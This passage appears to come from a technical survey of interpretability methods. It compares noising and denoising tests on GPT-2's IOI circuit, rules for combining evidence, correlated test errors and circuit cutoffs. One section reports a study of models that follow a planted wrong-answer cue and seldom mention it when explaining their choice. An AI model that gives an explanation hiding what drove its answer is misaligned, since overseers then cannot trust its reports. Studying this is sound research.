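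*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, neither the effect of patching a component nor the effect of ablating it limits the size of the other. It constructs sets of redundant components in which patching any one flips the model's answer, but ablating any one only halves the margin and leaves the answer unchanged.

A similar mismatch appears in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares heads in the same position across layers. For one position, ablating the head does the most damage in the first layer, but restoring it helps most in a different layer. For the other two positions, both effects peak at layers 12 and 13 on a multiplication task.

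### How often the two tests disagree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head in several models by each effect and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ by one word, and 0.509 for IOI with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for the same IOI task was 0.15.

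They also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ change in the head's output × change in the other information × maximum curvature

Curvature here means how far the later layers' response departs from a straight line. If those layers only add the head's contribution to the rest, as in the ADDER gate, the interaction is zero.

Noising and denoising seldom conflict in transformers compiled from known programs, which researchers use to check circuit-finding methods. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found essentially no interaction anywhere in 99 of them. The compiler stores each variable separately, so changing one rarely alters the effect of another. A rule for combining the two tests may therefore look better on these programs than it would on a trained model.

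### The pattern in the IOI circuit

Head 9.9, a name mover, has a much larger denoising effect than noising effect, and its interaction is −2.281. Restoring it in a corrupted run is almost enough to produce the right name, while removing it from a clean run does little damage because the rest of the model compensates for most of the loss. The table compares this head with some others from the circuit, using Vaidvanathan and colleagues' averages over 1,000 prompt pairs.

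| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | Interaction | Average of PIE and NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1.43 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 0.31 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 | 0.30 |
| 3.0 | Detects repeated names | 0.000 | 0.544 | +0.544 | 0.27 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect repeated names | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 | 0.55 |
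| 10.7 | Works against the right name | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 | −1.43 |

PIE and NIE each miss a different group of heads. Four backup heads that behave much like name movers rank between 4th and 12th of 144 by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. Nine heads further upstream, including 3.0 and 5.5, help the model identify which name occurs twice. All nine rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only 5.5 does by PIE.

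The upstream heads had almost no chance of passing the denoising test, because the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Even when the signal about which name is repeated is restored, the name movers have no "Mary" to copy.

Sampling error can't explain these differences. The interaction for head 9.9 is −2.281 ± 0.066 (95% interval). For head 11.2 it is 0.002 ± 0.005, so the two tests agree and a researcher could reasonably pool them. The interaction requires no further runs once both tests have been run, so it is worth computing before deciding whether to treat a disagreement as noise. With few prompts the answer will often be unclear, because the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts is larger than its mean for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads.

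### What each rule does with the pattern

The counts below come from applying two cutoffs to the published rankings. A head passes a test if it ranks in the top 12 under the stricter cutoff, or in the top 26 under the more lenient one.

| Rule | Circuit heads accepted (of 26) | Name-mover-like backups (of 4) | Upstream heads (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests, top 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Both tests, top 26 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
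| Either test, top 12 | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| Either test, top 26 | 23 | 4 | 9 |

With the strict cut-off, the unanimous rule drops both groups entirely. With the lenient one, it keeps three of the backups but only one upstream head. Accepting a head that passes either test works much better. At the strict cut-off, this rule finds 18 circuit heads and accepts none from outside the circuit. At the lenient one, it finds every circuit head except the three that lower the right name's score, which rank near the bottom because the ranking uses signed effects. But it also accepts at least 12 heads from outside the circuit. As with any 1-of-n rule, acceptance shows only that a head has at least one of the two effects.

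If researchers add a third test, the result of a majority vote depends on which property they test twice. If two of the three tests are forms of ablation, a head like 3.0 can pass by two votes to one, while a head like 9.0, a backup that ranks 128th by NIE, fails. If two are forms of denoising, the results could be reversed.

Testing in stages can have the same effect as requiring a component to pass both tests. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* screens heads by ablation and runs activation patching on only the top 50. If a researcher screened the IOI heads this way by noising, head 9.0 and the name mover 9.6, which ranks 142nd by NIE, would not reach the denoising test.

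Averaging gives head 9.9 an effect of 1.43, which estimates neither its PIE nor its NIE. The average is the PIE plus half the interaction, so it divides the interaction equally between the head and the rest of the model. This is a consistent way to assign credit, but it hides how a head works. Heads 9.6, 10.10 and 3.0 all have averages of about 0.3, although the model does better without 9.6, is barely affected by removing 10.10, and depends on 3.0. Inverse-variance weighting would instead give 9.9 a pooled effect of 0.76, only because the noising effect varies less from prompt to prompt.

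Depending on the null hypothesis, a combined p-value can show that a head has at least one of the two effects or that it has both, but not which effect a head has if it has only one.

Bayes' rule can handle the pattern if the researcher uses a separate hypothesis for each role. Suppose that 12 of the 24 causal heads in the standard example write the answer directly and have backups, while the other 12 support them from upstream. Direct heads pass denoising with probability 0.8 and noising with probability 0.1. Upstream heads have the opposite rates, and heads with no role pass each test with probability 0.1. Given a head's role, the two results are independent. A head that passes noising and fails denoising then has these probabilities:

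upstream role = 8.64 / 19.68 = 0.44

direct role = 0.24 / 19.68 = 0.01

no role = 10.8 / 19.68 = 0.55

The numerators are the average numbers of heads of each type with that result. A researcher who used the single hypothesis "this head is causal", with a sensitivity of 0.8 for both tests, would estimate the chance that the head has any role at 0.26 instead of the correct 0.45. For a head that passes both tests, the estimate would be 0.93 instead of 0.62. Real circuits also contain heads that tend to pass both tests, and these would need their own hypothesis.

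A weighted score also needs a separate total for each role. In this example, failing the denoising test multiplies the odds of an upstream role over a direct one by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so a failure should add points to the upstream total and subtract points from the direct total.

### Separating AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the disagreement to classify edges. They show that noising can find every edge of an AND or ADDER gate, while denoising can find every edge of an OR or ADDER gate. They therefore search for a circuit twice, once with each test, and sort the edges:

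- **AND:** edges that only noising finds.
- **OR:** edges that only denoising finds.
- **ADDER:** edges that both find.

The unanimous rule would keep only the ADDER edges, so the resulting circuit would neither reproduce the model's behaviour nor be complete. To reproduce the behaviour, a circuit needs every edge of the AND and ADDER gates and at least one edge of each OR gate. To be complete, meaning that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, it needs every edge of the OR and ADDER gates and at least one edge of each AND gate.

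Chen and colleagues instead combine the two tests when searching. In ACDC, they add the change in output from noising an edge to the change from denoising it, and delete the edge if the total is below the threshold, so a large change in either test can be enough to keep an edge. For gradient methods, they add the scores from the two tests. For edge pruning, they train a set of edge values with each test and average the two sets.

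They tested this in GPT-2 small on IOI, the greater-than task and a grammar task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit hurt performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The gap was largest for the gradient method, which misses OR gates completely because it measures each edge while all the others are intact. The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the noising circuits, and both outperformed circuits from denoising alone.

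The search in *Slaying the Hydra* gained nothing from adding the two effects, perhaps partly because a circuit's score for reproducing behaviour does not improve when it includes a second edge of an OR gate, since one is enough.

Combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For edge pruning on IOI with 1,000 edges, two noising circuits differed by about 90 more edges on average than two combined circuits. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OR gates, because a noising search keeps one edge of each gate more or less arbitrarily. But averaging two separately trained sets of edge values would probably make the result more stable even without OR gates, so a fairer comparison would average two noising runs.

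To check the gate labels, they removed one or two edges feeding the same component. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The labels also fit what Wang and colleagues had found about IOI. AND gates mostly combine heads with different functions, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head, while OR gates mostly connect heads with the same function.

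However, the labels depend on where the researcher cuts off each list. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges will appear only in the larger circuit and look like AND edges. Giving both circuits the same number of edges, as Chen and colleagues do, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If we sort the IOI heads in the same way, head 9.9 looks like part of an OR gate when each list contains the top 10 heads and like part of an ADDER gate when each contains the top 26. Its interaction, which cancels 89% of its PIE, is the same in both cases.

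Real interactions can also be more complicated than gates. A backup head with a smaller NIE than PIE looks like one input of an OR gate whose other inputs are the name movers, so it should matter more once the name movers are ablated. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all three name movers changed the NIE by less than 0.02 for three of the four name-mover-like backups. The NIE of head 10.2, a backup with only a small interaction, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Tests on single heads can show that a head's effect depends on the rest of the model, but identifying which other heads it depends on requires ablating heads together.

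### Reporting a profile of roles

A researcher can report each property separately rather than combine these results into one verdict. This is more informative than describing each head only as "in the circuit". Head 9.9 supplies the name directly but is largely replaceable, head 3.0 is needed but useless on its own, and head 10.7 works against the right answer.

A profile can cover more than two properties. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) distinguishes necessity from three other claims about an attention head:

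- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read the relevant information from the head's output, whether or not the model uses it.
- **Ablation reversal:** restoring the head's clean output in the same prompt repairs the damage from ablation.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the head's output into a prompt that calls for a different computation shifts the answer towards that of the original prompt, by more than matched controls do.

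A head could pass the necessity, decodability and ablation reversal tests but fail the transfer test, perhaps because its output means something only in the prompt that produced it. A majority vote would pass this head three to one and hide the transfer failure, which is the most interesting result.

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) assigns roles to heads without corrupted prompts. The method attaches a gate to each head that scales its output by a number between 0 and 1, and trains all the gates together so that the model predicts the right text. It does this twice, first with slight pressure on the gates towards 1 and then with slight pressure towards 0. A head is facilitating if its gate stays high both times, interfering if its gate stays low both times, and irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure.

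Repeating the training with a different random seed often changed the heads' roles. On syntax questions, 72% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B were facilitating in at least one of ten runs, but only 1.2% were in all ten. A rule that accepts only heads that are facilitating in every run would reject nearly all of them, while a rule that accepts heads that are facilitating in any run would accept most of them.

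On mathematics, 38% of the same model's heads were facilitating in all ten runs, so the method doesn't always give unstable results. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the simpler tasks, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. If that is right, a head that is facilitating in three runs out of ten has a real role in some of those sets. The number of runs in which a head is facilitating would then indicate how replaceable it is rather than how likely it is to be causal.

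### When a decision needs one verdict

Researchers sometimes have to go beyond reporting a profile and make a decision, which usually determines which property matters. For example, someone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model has to decide which neurons to change. If all of a gate's inputs are on, changing one is enough to switch off an AND gate, but an OR gate stays on until every input has changed. Preserving a behaviour is like keeping the gate on, which requires preserving every input to an AND gate but only one input to an OR gate.

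In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply their gate analysis to unlearning, which means removing some of a model's knowledge while keeping its other abilities. They find one circuit for the harmful answers and another for the abilities they want to keep. They use noising and denoising to label the gates in both, then write the gates as a logical formula that requires the first circuit to be off and the second to be on. A standard solver assigns each neuron a 1 (leave alone) or a 0 (change). If no assignment satisfies the whole formula, the solver minimizes the number of conflicting neurons.

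The method first trains the neurons marked 0 so that the model stops giving the harmful answers. It then trains the conflicting neurons on both goals at once, since they serve both circuits. Chen and colleagues report more thorough forgetting and better retention than earlier localization methods on data sets about cyberattacks, biological hazards and harmful requests.

They keep the results of the two tests separate until the goal is fixed, without needing a general verdict on whether a neuron is causal. Even then, they use three categories instead of two. They treat ADDER gates, which don't fit the logical formula, as OR gates in the circuit to be removed and as AND gates in the circuit to be kept. Both choices are cautious because they require changing every input to remove a behaviour and protecting every input to keep one.

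### Identification assumptions

Researchers can have a full set of test results and still not know which causal claim the results support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a common mistake in which a researcher patches a set of components, sees the behaviour change, and calls the set "the mechanism". That label implies that the components are necessary and that no others would do, but the experiment shows only that changing them is one way to change the output. The paper recommends adding a noising test as a practical step, but notes that a claim of necessity also has to specify what stays fixed when the component changes. What stays fixed differs between noising and denoising.

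Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make a broader argument under the slogan "Validation is not identification". Validation measures what happened when the researcher intervened, such as how much of the logit difference a patch restored. Identification is the argument that this result supports a particular causal claim, and it depends on assumptions. For activation patching they list three:

- **Circuit completeness:** the components under test include every causal pathway.
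- **Pathway exclusivity:** patching doesn't activate other pathways that are normally dormant.
- **Metric sufficiency:** the behaviour score reflects the causal property of interest.

In IOI, head 10.2 violates the second assumption, since its effect grows sixfold when the name movers are ablated. Running more tests wouldn't reveal this unless one of them ablated the name movers as a group. If every test relies on the same false assumption, no rule for combining their results can correct for it.

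Lin and Liu checked ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five of the ten treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required. Two people then coded each paper in a larger set of 30 and again found no such section, but this is weak evidence because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely mention one. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how disagreements between the coders were settled.

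They propose that researchers who make causal claims should list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They acknowledge the objection that such sections could become boilerplate. For noising and denoising, at least, researchers can give readers something to check by reporting the interaction and its confidence interval. The interaction measures how much a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

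## When tests share an ablation baseline or a set of corrupted prompts

Two tests of the same property can agree because both are wrong for the same reason. A second pass adds a lot of evidence only if a head that passed the first test by mistake would probably fail the second. Tests that share a baseline, prompt pairs, a metric or a prompt sample are often wrong about the same heads.

### How tests come to share errors

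A poor baseline mostly produces false passes in tests of necessity. Zero ablation or random noise can damage the model no matter which head the researcher ablates, so every test that uses that baseline can make an irrelevant head look necessary.

The same damage has the opposite effect when a researcher tests whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating everything outside it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) defend mean ablation on this basis, accepting that an average can be an unnatural value but arguing that this should lower a circuit's score much more often than raise it. They also test necessity by ablating the circuit itself and checking that performance collapses. The two tests complement each other because a damaging baseline makes the necessity test too easy to pass but the sufficiency test too hard.

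Corrupted prompts mostly produce false fails. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, which makes circuits smaller and easier to read. In one task, the model has to follow a variable name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the line that creates the variable. The model uses the variable's name to find that line and retrieve the type.

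The name differs from pair to pair but is the same within each pair, so patching replaces it with itself. As Gao and colleagues point out, patching therefore misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, although the model needs that part for the task. Noising, denoising and attribution patching all give an effect of zero, and more pairs of the same kind won't change the result. Mean ablation finds this part, because an average over many texts doesn't preserve any particular name. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that patching made good scores much easier to get but led to less satisfying circuits.

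A shared metric can distort several tests at once. Miller and colleagues compared two ways to compute the share of the logit difference that the IOI circuit recovers. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores, and some prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. This can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the denominator is then close to zero. If several tests use the per-prompt score on the same prompts, a few such prompts can dominate the results of all of them.

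Tests on the same prompts also share sampling error. When Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts for GPT-2 small, the search sometimes switched between distinct circuits rather than finding variations of one. Several tests on one sample might all support the same circuit, but their agreement would be weak evidence about the results on another sample. Using more prompts reduces sampling error but not error caused by the baseline.

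### How much shared choices affect results

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies on six choices, including what to ablate, what to replace it with and at which positions in the text. No two studies made the same six choices. The IOI circuit's score fell when Miller and colleagues ablated at every position instead of only at those the circuit specifies. The score rose steadily as they used more prompts to compute the mean baseline.

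Miller and colleagues also showed that using different algorithms doesn't help if they share a baseline. Three search algorithms had failed to fully recover the known circuits of two toy transformers. All three used or approximated resample ablation, but the reference circuits included edges that matter only under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference to the edges that matter under resample ablation, and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges instead of whole components, all three recovered it perfectly. So a test can score very well because it uses the same baseline as the reference it is judged against.

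Méloux and colleagues changed the settings of a gradient-based search in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On the greater-than task, changing both how scores were combined across prompts and the kind of replacement value gave two circuits, with 28 and 10 edges, that shared only three edges. Yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. The results for IOI were as varied but are harder to interpret, because every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and low overlap between circuits that don't work is not surprising.

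Editing the model can also produce an effect regardless of what the edit contains. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models seldom mentioned the cue when asked to explain their choice, so Eftekharizadeh tested whether the cue still influenced the computation behind the explanation.

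One test copied activations from the model's run on the question into its run on the explanation, which moved the output by 0.194. Copying activations from a run whose cue named a different wrong answer moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which answer the cue named.

In another test, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the model's activations that encodes which answer the cue named. In one model the direction fitted the data very well, and editing activations along it had a larger effect than editing along a random direction with similar statistics. But a direction fitted with scrambled cue labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, which the comparison with the random direction alone would not have revealed.

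A third kind of evidence, a small set of components that seemed to carry the effect, also failed its control. A researcher who just counted favourable results could have reported three kinds of support for the claim. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the influence is not established but does not rule it out, because it might act by a route that the tests missed. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits being compared differed in size.

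### The standard example with shared results

Suppose that, for half of the heads, all three tests return a single shared result, which has the usual sensitivity of 0.8 and false positive rate of 0.1. For the other half, the tests are independent as before. The unanimous rule then has these rates:

sensitivity = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.656

false positive rate = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.0505

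For the 2-of-3 rule, the same calculation gives 0.848 and 0.064.

| Rule | Causal heads, independent tests | Other heads, independent tests | Causal heads, half shared | Other heads, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 19.2 | 12 | 19.2 | 12 |
| 1-of-3 | 23.8 | 32.5 | 21.5 | 22.3 |
| 2-of-3 | 21.5 | 3.4 | 20.4 | 7.7 |
| 3-of-3 | 12.3 | 0.1 | 15.7 | 6.1 |

The correlation reduces the main drawback of the unanimous rule, which now misses about 8 causal heads instead of 12. But it also removes most of the rule's protection against false positives. Requiring a head to pass all three tests only halves the false positive rate of a single test, whereas with independent tests it would cut that rate by a factor of 100. A head that passes all three has a 0.72 probability of being causal, down from 0.99. The 2-of-3 rule still makes fewer errors than the unanimous rule, 11.3 against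 14.3, but the difference is half as large as with independent tests.

If the tests share a result for only one head in ten, the unanimous rule accepts 1.3 non-causal heads on average, 11 times as many as with independent tests. Sensitivity rises only from 0.51 to 0.54. Nobody seems to have measured how often real causal tests share results, so the figure of 0.99 is hard to rely on.

Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If the tests share results for half the heads, the unanimous rule accepts at least 6 non-causal heads however many tests there are, and the number of accepted causal heads falls towards 9.6 as more are added. At that limit, 62% of the accepted heads are causal, the same as with a single test.

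The effect of a shared error also depends on whether it causes false failures or false passes. Suppose the shared prompt pairs make causal heads fail several tests at once, but the tests are independent for the other heads. The unanimous rule then accepts 15.7 causal heads and still only 0.1 non-causal heads, so sharing improves it. The 1-of-3 rule does worse, missing 2.5 causal heads instead of 0.2. If a damaging baseline instead makes non-causal heads pass several tests at once, the unanimous rule accepts 12.3 causal heads and 6.1 others. The baseline is therefore the main concern for researchers who require every test to pass, while the corrupted prompts are the main concern for those who accept any pass.

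When half the results are shared, the first pass multiplies the odds that a head is causal by 8, but the second multiplies them by only 1.6. A third pass lowers the odds very slightly, multiplying them by 0.99. A head with two passes and one fail has a 0.74 probability of being causal, a little more than a head with three passes. Because the three tests disagree on that head, they did not share a result, so its two passes count as independent evidence.

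This reversal depends on results being either fully shared or fully independent. If the tests instead produced normally distributed scores with correlated errors, three passes would still be stronger evidence than two. But full agreement can be a warning sign when there is a real chance the tests are repeating a single result.

### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

Philosophers have studied the same question in general terms. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence does. Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the thesis can be false.

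In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or useless. A useless instrument gives a positive report at random, with probability a. Two positive reports from one instrument support the hypothesis more than one report from each of two instruments when

(1 − a) × (1 − r) > 0.5

Suppose a head has the usual one-in-six prior and the tests have r = 0.2 and a = 0.2. A useless test would pass the head twice in a row only 4% of the time, so two passes suggest that the test works. If it works, the head must be causal. With two separate tests, each pass is weaker evidence that the other test is reliable.

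Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science are rarely random. If an economist computes a correlation twice from the same misleading data, the answer will be the same both times. In Claveau's model, an unreliable source is biased and always gives the same report. A second positive report from the same source then adds nothing, and a report from an independent source is always better. The table gives the probability that the head is causal after two passes under each model. After one pass, it is 0.31 under both.

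| If unreliable tests | Same test twice | Two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Give random results | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Are biased | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Claveau's model better describes tests that share a baseline or a set of prompt pairs, because repeating such a test repeats the error, even on new prompts of the same kind. Bovens and Hartmann's model applies better to a test whose errors come mainly from small samples.

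In Claveau's model, the variety of evidence thesis still has exceptions when two sources are partly independent, but only if each source has less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Landes (2021), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that Claveau measured partial independence badly and that these exceptions disappear with a better measure.

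Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found exceptions with more trustworthy sources when the reports concern different consequences of the hypothesis. In one example, a source has a 75% chance of being reliable, and each consequence is unlikely even if the hypothesis is true. A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second positive report from the same source about a different consequence lowers it to 0.67. If the source were reliable, both unlikely consequences would have to hold, so the more likely explanation is that the source always gives positive reports.

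A damaging baseline could cause the same problem. If a head passes a test that even causal heads rarely pass, and the test uses the same baseline as an earlier one, the baseline may explain the pass better than the head being causal does.

Claveau and Grenier also found that replacing a fully shared source with a fully independent one always strengthened the evidence, while testing a second consequence instead of retesting the first sometimes weakened it. This suggests repeating a test of the same property with a different baseline before testing another property with the old one. For partly independent sources, they found exceptions to the thesis in numerical calculations even when the sources were reliable, and they call it at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

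The result also depends on what an unreliable source is like. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, assume that a biased source can still respond partly to the truth. Repeating the same experiment can then be better than varying it. Whether it is better depends on how informative a biased result is compared with an unbiased one, not on how likely bias is. Landes and Destercke (2025), in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, found exceptions to two versions of the thesis when the probabilities are known only imprecisely.

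### Reducing the dependence

The most direct remedy is to vary the baseline and the prompts. With three baselines and three sets of prompt pairs, a researcher can run all nine combinations. If a head passes on every prompt set, but only with zero ablation, the baseline is the likely reason, which a count of three passes out of nine would not show.

Testing every combination of three baselines and three prompt sets takes nine tests per head, or 1,296 for 144 heads. Pairing each baseline with a different prompt set takes only three tests per head, or 432 in total, and no two tests of the same head share a baseline or a prompt set. But if the results disagree, the researcher can't tell whether the baseline or the prompts were responsible.

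Changing the baseline can also change which question a test addresses. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the researcher wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that behavior as given. Tests with different baselines should count as repeated tests of one property only if those baselines suit the same question. With random noise, the strength of the noise is also part of the question. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing a range of strengths because the circuits they found changed with the amount of noise.

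### Measuring the dependence

If varying the tests is impractical, a researcher can estimate how often they err together by running them on components that play no part in the behaviour. For example, each test might wrongly pass about 10% of 120 attention heads of this kind. About one head would then pass both tests if they were independent, and six or seven would if the tests shared half their results.

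Researchers should leave out the causal heads, which pass together because they are causal. In the standard example, the pass-or-fail results of two tests would have a correlation of 0.40 across all 144 heads even if the tests' errors were independent. But researchers rarely know which heads are irrelevant. They can instead use artificial cases, such as Shi and colleagues' randomly added edges or Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels, though real components may behave differently.

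Researchers also can't detect shared false fails by testing irrelevant components. If the prompt pairs hide part of a circuit, the tests will miss that part but still correctly give zero for heads outside the circuit. To detect this problem, researchers need to test a component they already know is causal.

An estimated correlation can correct a combined p-value. When three tests are independent and the global null is true, Fisher's statistic has a mean of 6 and a variance of 12. Positive correlation raises the variance but not the mean. In 1975 the statistician Morton Brown proposed comparing the statistic with a chi-squared distribution rescaled to have the right mean and variance. For one-sided tests whose scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, each pair of tests adds approximately this much to the variance:

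2 × ρ × (3.25 + 0.75 × ρ)

For the head with p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.30, Fisher's statistic was 18.06. If ρ = 0.5, the three pairs together add 10.9, so the variance is 22.9:

scale = 22.9 / (2 × 6) = 1.91

degrees of freedom = 2 × 6² / 22.9 = 3.15

The rescaled statistic is 18.06 / 1.91 = 9.5, which gives a p-value of 0.027 instead of 0.006. Like the other ways of combining p-values, the correction can't remove a shared bias. If a baseline damages the model no matter which head is ablated, each test has to compare the head's effect with the effects of irrelevant heads, instead of with zero, before the p-values are combined.

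A rougher approach is to calculate how many independent tests would be worth as much as the correlated ones. For an average of n equally precise results with correlation ρ, the effective number of tests is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three tests with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones, and any number of such tests are worth at most two. This conversion is exact for the precision of an average, but it can overstate the evidence from a count of passes. In the example with half-shared results, treating three passes as 1.5 independent ones gives a likelihood ratio of 8^1.5, or 22.6, and a probability of 0.82, but the correct probability is 0.72.

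### Grouping related tests

A researcher can also treat related tests as one, for example by giving each baseline a single vote. Suppose three tests use one baseline and three use another. Tests within each group share half their results, as before, but the two groups are independent. If each group decides by a 2-of-3 vote and a head must win both votes, the rule accepts 17.3 causal heads and 0.5 non-causal heads. If all six tests used the same baseline, a 4-of-6 vote would accept 20.4 causal heads and 6.1 non-causal ones.

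Researchers can group tests without knowing their exact correlation, but they have to decide which tests belong together. For example, noising and denoising rank heads almost identically when the two prompts differ by one word, so they could share a vote on those prompts but need separate votes on IOI. Grouping wastes evidence if the tests are independent, as does averaging e-values.

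## Graded importance or binary circuit membership

A vote gives a yes-or-no result for each head, but many of the other rules first produce a number, such as an average effect or a probability. The researcher can report that number directly or set a threshold, accepting heads that score above it and rejecting those below.

The case for a cutoff is mostly practical. To run a circuit on its own, a researcher has to decide for every edge whether it carries its clean value or a replacement. Ablating, editing or comparing circuits requires the same decision. Some search methods train a value between 0 and 1 for each edge, but they still round or threshold these values at the end to get a circuit.

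The argument against binary membership is that importance varies continuously. An edge just above the cutoff and one just below it may differ in importance by less than their sampling error, while two edges inside the circuit may differ a hundredfold. The circuit's boundary is therefore partly the analyst's choice, although a diagram makes it look like a fact about the model.

### ACDC and edge attribution patching

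Two search methods from 2023 make the cut at different stages. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which cuts during the search. It starts with the whole model, works backwards from the output, and does the following for each edge:

1. Give the edge its value from the corrupted prompt, as for all the edges removed so far.
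2. Measure how far the predictions have moved from the full model's, using the KL divergence.
3. If the divergence rose by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

Whether ACDC keeps an edge depends on which edges it has already removed. Suppose edges A and B back each other up. Removing A alone raises the divergence by 0.05, removing B alone raises it by 0.005, and removing both raises it by 1. If ACDC tests A first with a threshold of τ = 0.1, it removes A and then has to keep B. With τ = 0.01, it keeps A and removes B. The lower threshold therefore removes an edge that the higher one keeps, so the highest threshold an edge survives is not a reliable measure of its importance. Conmy and colleagues found that the order of testing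 changed the result in one of their own cases.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score every edge before choosing which to keep. Their method, edge attribution patching, computes the gradient estimate for each edge, sorts the edges by the estimate's absolute value and keeps the top k. They report results for all values of k. On two of three tasks, the ranking was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand.

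It did so even though the estimates were poor, explaining only 27% of the variation in the exact patching effects on the docstring task. A ranking can be useful even when the estimates behind it are inaccurate, but a cutoff stated as an effect size, such as 5% of the logit difference, requires accurate estimates. Syed and colleagues also found that filtering edges by attribution score and then running ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than attribution alone.

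### Averaging over circuit sizes

When researchers compare search methods, the choice of cutoff can determine which one scores best. To prevent this, Mueller and colleagues designed their benchmark's metrics, CPR and CMD, to average over ten circuit sizes. They count a component as all of its outgoing edges so that circuits made of whole components can be measured on the same scale as circuits made of edges, which means that each component adds a lot to a circuit's size. For IOI in GPT-2 small, basic attribution patching had a CMD of 0.38 when it scored components and 0.03 when it scored edges.

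The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Mueller and colleagues can therefore check the ranking of edges directly with AUROC, the chance that an edge in the circuit scores higher than one outside it. The best method reached 0.81. Exact patching of one edge at a time, again on fewer examples, reached only 0.28, worse than random scores.

Neither approach gives researchers a cutoff. Each of the ten circuits is still binary, and anyone studying one has to choose a size. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that analyse molecules, makes the same point about AUROC. A perfect score shows that some threshold separates the right parts from the wrong ones, but that threshold is harder to find in practice because nobody knows which parts are right.

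### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to build a circuit is to keep the n highest-scoring edges. This can leave useless fragments, because an edge does nothing if no other edge in the circuit carries information to it. For a copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges by integrated gradients and kept as many as their ACDC circuits had. In the four larger of their five models, these circuits gave the right word 2% to 15% of the time, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC. They needed two to five times as many edges to reach half the full model's accuracy.

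A greedy search avoids disconnected fragments by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. For each method, Tan and colleagues used validation data to choose between this search and the top-n rule, and between signed and absolute scores, so the rule for selecting edges was effectively part of the method they were testing.

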